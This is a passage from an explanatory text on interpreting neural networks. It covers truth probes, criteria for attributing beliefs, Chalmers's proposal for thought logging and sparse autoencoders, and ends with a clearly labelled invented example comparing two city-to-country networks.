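Accuracy alone can mislead, as it did with the probes Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023. Their dataset included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

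Coherence requires a model's beliefs to fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change whether the model believes it. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers. They may not know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. Burns and colleagues based a probing method on coherence in 2022, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it also failed when they reworded sentences with negations. Many properties besides truth are fairly coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners.

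Uniformity requires the same way of decoding beliefs to work across different subjects. Otherwise, researchers could not use a probe trained on cities and numbers to learn what a model believes about job applicants. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence in 2023 that models fall short of this requirement. The direction separating activations for true statements from those for false ones could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is partly practical. A model that represented truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no single representation of truth to find.

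The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella out in the rain, rather than a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend the newspaper instead. The test is harder to apply in general because a belief's effects depend on the model's other states. For example, true beliefs can help a model deceive someone as well as answer honestly.

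The hardest rival explanation to exclude is that the model represents common opinion rather than truth. On settled questions, what most people write is usually true, so a representation of common opinion could also be accurate, coherent and useful for predicting text. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions that most writers get wrong but that the model has learned enough to answer correctly.

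### From concepts to propositions

Herrmann and Levinstein's tests check whether a model believes a given sentence. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a larger goal that he calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would use the facts about a model's computations to list the model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. An entry might record that the model has the goal of winning a chess game and is 80% confident that a certain queen move will win it.

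Attributing a belief or goal to a model requires evidence of both the proposition it represents and its attitude toward that proposition. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the proposition is about an earthquake happening, the model might represent that the earthquake has happened, or it might have an earthquake as its goal.

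Chalmers places lasting attitudes in the weights and momentary ones in the activations. He thinks connectionist systems can have these attitudes, which don't need to be stored as sentence-like items. He also counts map-like representations if they can be right or wrong about the world.

Existing methods provide parts of such a log. According to Chalmers, causal tracing relies on a state's effect on the output, while probing relies on what the state correlates with. He considers both kinds of evidence important because many theories of mental content appeal to information, use, or both. But each method normally tests one proposition at a time, and neither easily distinguishes beliefs from goals.

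Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to re-express activations as a few active features from a very large set. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that unit, the model kept mentioning the bridge. But such units usually correspond to concepts, and a log of active concepts would not record how they combine.

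Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) made some progress on combining them. They used probes to find the names and countries that a model had read about, and another probe to find which name went with which country. This let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations. The method worked for a narrow range of prepared statements and is still far from producing an open-ended log.

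Some models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences. These sentences often misdescribe why a model gives its answer and may leave out important steps, so researchers still have to compare them with what happens inside the model.

Chalmers deliberately sets a low standard for attitudes. In his broad sense, even a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature. So an entry in a thought log would not show that a model has beliefs in Evans's sense, meaning beliefs it could use for many different purposes.

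### Matching evidence to claims

The table lists the evidence that each claim needs and the most likely source of error.

| Claim about a network | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It conforms to a rule | Correct outputs across the cases the rule covers, including new ones | A different rule may fit the same cases |
| It carries certain information | A probe that works on new inputs and does much better than on random labels or an untrained network | The probe may have learned the answers itself |
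| It uses the information | Changing the information, and little else, changes the output in the expected way | The change may work through a path the network does not normally use |
| It has a causal common factor for a pattern | Changing one mechanism changes all the cases in the pattern alike and leaves others alone | An edit may override several separate mechanisms |
| It has a structural representation | Relations among its vehicles match relations in the domain, and disturbing the match makes the network do worse | With a free choice of mapping, almost anything matches |
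| It has a belief-like state | A state that is mostly accurate and coherent, works across subjects and guides many kinds of output | Common opinion may coincide with truth in the test sentences |

These claims can't be ranked in a single order by strength, because a network can have a causal common factor without any structural representation, and it can have a structural representation without a single mechanism for the rule that maintains it. Attributing a theory in Stich and Nichols's wide sense requires less than most of these claims do.

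The evidence also has to concern the part of the network that the claim is about. A probe reads activations, so it can show what information a network's activations carry about a particular input. To show that information came from the weights, researchers have to rule out that it came from the input or the probe.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. Two networks are trained to name the country a city is in, using questions about ten cities in each of ten countries, with several wordings for each city. The first network has memorized a hundred city-country pairs, with a separate path from each city through the middle layer to the name of its country. In the second network, all ten cities in a country activate the same group of units in the middle layer, and this group produces the country's name. A tester who doesn't know how either network works might get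 these results.

| Test | Memorized pairs | Common mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in a new wording | 100% | 100% |
| Probe reads the country, same cities in a new wording | 99% | 99% |
| Probe reads a random label for each city | 99% | 28% |
| Probe reads the country, cities left out of its training | 10% | 99% |
| Answer changes to "Japan" when middle activations for Osaka replace those for Lyon | Yes | Yes |
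| French cities that go wrong when the tester disables the units Lyon depends on | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| French cities answered "Spain" when the tester redirects those units to "Spain" | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Other cities affected by either change | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The correct answers do not distinguish the networks, but they show that both have stored information in their weights. The questions mention only cities, so the right countries must come from what the networks have learned. Both networks therefore have a small theory of geography in the wide sense.

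The first probe result doesn't help either. In the first network, the middle activations show which city the question is about, so the probe can learn each city's country by itself, and it can learn random labels the same way. It would do just as well on an untrained network whose activations distinguished the cities. In the second network, the middle activations show only the country. The probe has to give all ten cities in a country the same label, so it can match the random labels at most about 28% of the time. Its selectivity is 0 points for the first network and 71 for the second.

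Testing the probe on cities left out of its training gives the same result. For the first network, the probe does no better than guessing among ten countries. This network's information about countries is in the weights from the middle units to the output, which a probe of the middle layer cannot detect, so the probe's failure does not show that the network lacks that information.

Swapping the middle-layer activations for Osaka and Lyon shows that both networks use that layer. Because the tester swaps the whole layer, the effect is not an illusion of the kind that Makelov and colleagues found. But the swap transfers the identity of a city in the first network and only that of a country in the second. The answer is "Japan" in both cases, so it does not show which was transferred.

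Only the last three tests check directly for a causal common factor. Disabling the units for Lyon makes the second network give wrong answers for all ten French cities. But this could also happen if the cities had ten separate paths that lay close together and the tester damaged them all. Redirecting the units is more informative, because the network then gives the same wrong answer, "Spain", for all ten cities. To avoid creating a new path, the tester should change only the weights that lead out of the units Lyon already depended on. If only five cities had changed to "Spain", the network might have had two mechanisms for France, like the speaker with two states for "a".

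The second network also had to memorize something, since nothing in the name "Lyon" shows that the city is in France. Its French cities all share the step from being in France to the answer "France". On Davies's account, the network is a good candidate for tacit knowledge of ten simple rules, one for each country.

To claim that a network has a structural representation, a researcher would have to show, for example, that its activations for neighbouring countries are similar and that it uses this similarity to answer questions about which countries share a border. To claim that it has a belief-like state, the researcher could start by testing whether it rejects "Lyon is not in France" and can use Lyon's location to plan a trip.
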